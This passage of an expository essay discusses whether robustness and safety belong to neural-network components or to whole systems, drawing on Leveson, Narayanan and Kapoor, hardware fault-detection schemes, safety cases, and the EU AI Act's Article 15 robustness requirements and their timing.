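Safety engineers have a more general objection to looking for safety in components. Nancy Leveson, who had helped to show that independently written programs fail together, states in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements under given conditions, and safety as the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while releasing toxins. Conversely, operators who break the rules to avert an accident are unreliable but safe.

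One of Leveson's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, after sailing with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, and the car deck had no dividers to stop water from running to one side. The ship's speed and the shallow water may also have contributed. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made the crossing safely with its bow doors open, but that one crossing didn't establish that ships of that class were robust to open doors. Leveson adds that the people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions given the information they had.

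Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. A model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. Better defences, such as scanners that check incoming mail, are outside the model. They were writing mainly about misuse, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and adversarial inputs. They also allowed exceptions for a few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used, and denied that work on models is useless.

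Neither argument shows that components lack robustness. Leveson's claim is about safety. Robustness, as performance under stated perturbations, is closer to what Leveson calls reliability, which components can have. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" work on a model's general behaviour from the "downstream" practice of traditional engineers, who assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather.

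Measurements of a component also help to predict what a system will do. Let A(f, δ) again be the performance of network f under disturbance δ, and let P(δ) be how often that disturbance occurs at a particular site. Then

expected performance at the site = sum over δ of P(δ) · A(f, δ)

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of sharp pictures and 60% of blurred ones. Its expected accuracy is 93% at a clinic where 5% of pictures are blurred, and 81% at one where 40% are blurred. The classifier determines the accuracy on each kind of picture (A), and the clinic determines how often each kind occurs (P). The same classifier therefore has a different average-case robustness at each clinic, although it responds to any given picture in the same way.

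The component's performance also determines how much the rest of the system has to do. If a model makes errors on 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of them, errors get through in 0.5% of cases. If a new scanner raises the model's error rate to 20%, the reviewer has to catch 97.5% of the errors to keep the final rate at 0.5%.

These calculations fail if the parts affect one another in ways the measurements left out. Staff who trust the classifier may take less care with their photographs, which changes P, and a tired reviewer may miss the same ambiguous cases as the model. Leveson's approach is designed to find such interactions. According to the trade magazine Control, Leveson has warned that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

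Robustness can make a system less safe. Leveson points out that designers sometimes have to choose between switching to a safe state and continuing to operate at greater risk. A program that crashes when its memory fails alerts its operators at once, but a language model that loses a point of accuracy and keeps running does not. If the fault has used up one of the model's internal backups, the next fault may be far more serious.

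### Relying on it in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers who build neural networks into hardware have warned for decades against basing a safety case on natural fault tolerance. Demidenko and Piuri (2002), in *Concurrent diagnosis in digital implementations of neural networks*, cite several earlier studies for the view that relying on this tolerance alone is neither suitable nor safe. They were concerned with uses where lives or missions depend on the network, especially where repair is difficult.

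They proposed detecting each fault, locating the faulty neuron and switching to a spare. One of their detection methods stores every whole number N as 3N. Adding two such numbers gives another multiple of 3, and so does multiplying one by an ordinary whole number. A flipped bit changes the stored number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so dividing by 3 leaves a remainder and reveals the fault. For example, 5 becomes 15, which is 1111 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 4 gives 11, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

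Two flips can escape the check, since changes of 1 and 2 add up to 3, which the check misses. The nonlinear step in each neuron also usually needs a different check. But the method doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It detects a single flip as reliably in a critical weight as in one that hardly matters, and it alerts the operators to the error.

Demidenko and Piuri studied much smaller networks than today's language models, but newer evidence mostly supports their caution. A model that loses little performance to random flips on average can still have a few weights whose loss would ruin it.

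A safety case could still make use of unengineered robustness. Builders rely on the strength of timber, although nobody designed trees to hold up roofs. They grade the beams, load them well below their limit and inspect them for rot. A safety case could treat a network similarly if someone had measured the robustness of the exact version in use, under the disturbances expected at the site, and left a margin. This seems defensible for random faults and ordinary variation in the input, where the average matters and sampling can estimate it. Relying on such robustness against attackers is much harder to justify, because researchers are still discovering how attackers can make a network fail and lack the centuries of experience that builders have with beams.

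### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. These are systems with certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. According to the European Commission's published text of *Article 15*, they must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. Developers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but don't have to. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

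The requirement applies to the system, so a fragile network with a good backup could in principle satisfy it. It is less clear whether a naturally robust network would be enough. A developer who did nothing to make the network robust would apparently not have taken the required measures. A developer who measured the same natural robustness, monitored it and retested it after each update would have a better argument, though this is an interpretation and not settled law. The phrase "as resilient as possible" also doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and aim to connect their terms with those of machine-learning research.

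Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery now has a separate route, under which the Commission must write requirements for AI safety components that reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

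The delay is partly due to late technical standards. These are supposed to give developers concrete ways to comply, and without them there is no agreed test for "as resilient as possible". The existing ISO/IEC 25059 offers little help with components because it defines robustness as an ability "of a system", as quoted in the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*.

The 2026 regulation also clarifies that AI performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. Two copies of a network that detects people near a machine could therefore fall into different categories if one provider sells it to stop the machine before it injures someone and another sells it to save electricity when nobody is there.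 Under this rule, being a safety component is an extrinsic property in McKitrick's sense.

### Robustness that nobody specified

Leveson notes that nothing counts as a failure unless someone has specified or assumed a requirement. If a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody required them to stop a car in that distance. Usually nobody has set a requirement for unengineered robustness either. If an update halves a model's tolerance of flipped bits, the new version still passes every test its developers wrote, so they have no reason to look further.

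Choosing a model by ordinary accuracy alone can favour the fragile version. It would have selected the oscillator network with four-dimensional arrows, which had almost no resistance to attack. Retraining can also make a model more fragile. Further training on ImageNet, for example, reduced CLIP models' robustness to new kinds of image.

The effect of compression is harder to predict. Pruning might remove backups nobody knew about, although it usually did little harm to fault tolerance in older, small networks. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers, another common way to shrink a model, may improve its tolerance of flipped bits. Moving a model to different hardware can remove error correction without changing the model.

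The remedy is for developers to write the property down as a requirement once someone has discovered it. The requirement should name the disturbances, their strength and the lowest acceptable performance, and the developers should repeat the test after every change to the weights, the format or the hardware. This can take many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 random faults cause a serious failure, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a serious failure. Strictly, these trials apply only to the version tested, so a developer who updates a model every month would need another 30,000 each time, unless there is good evidence that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.
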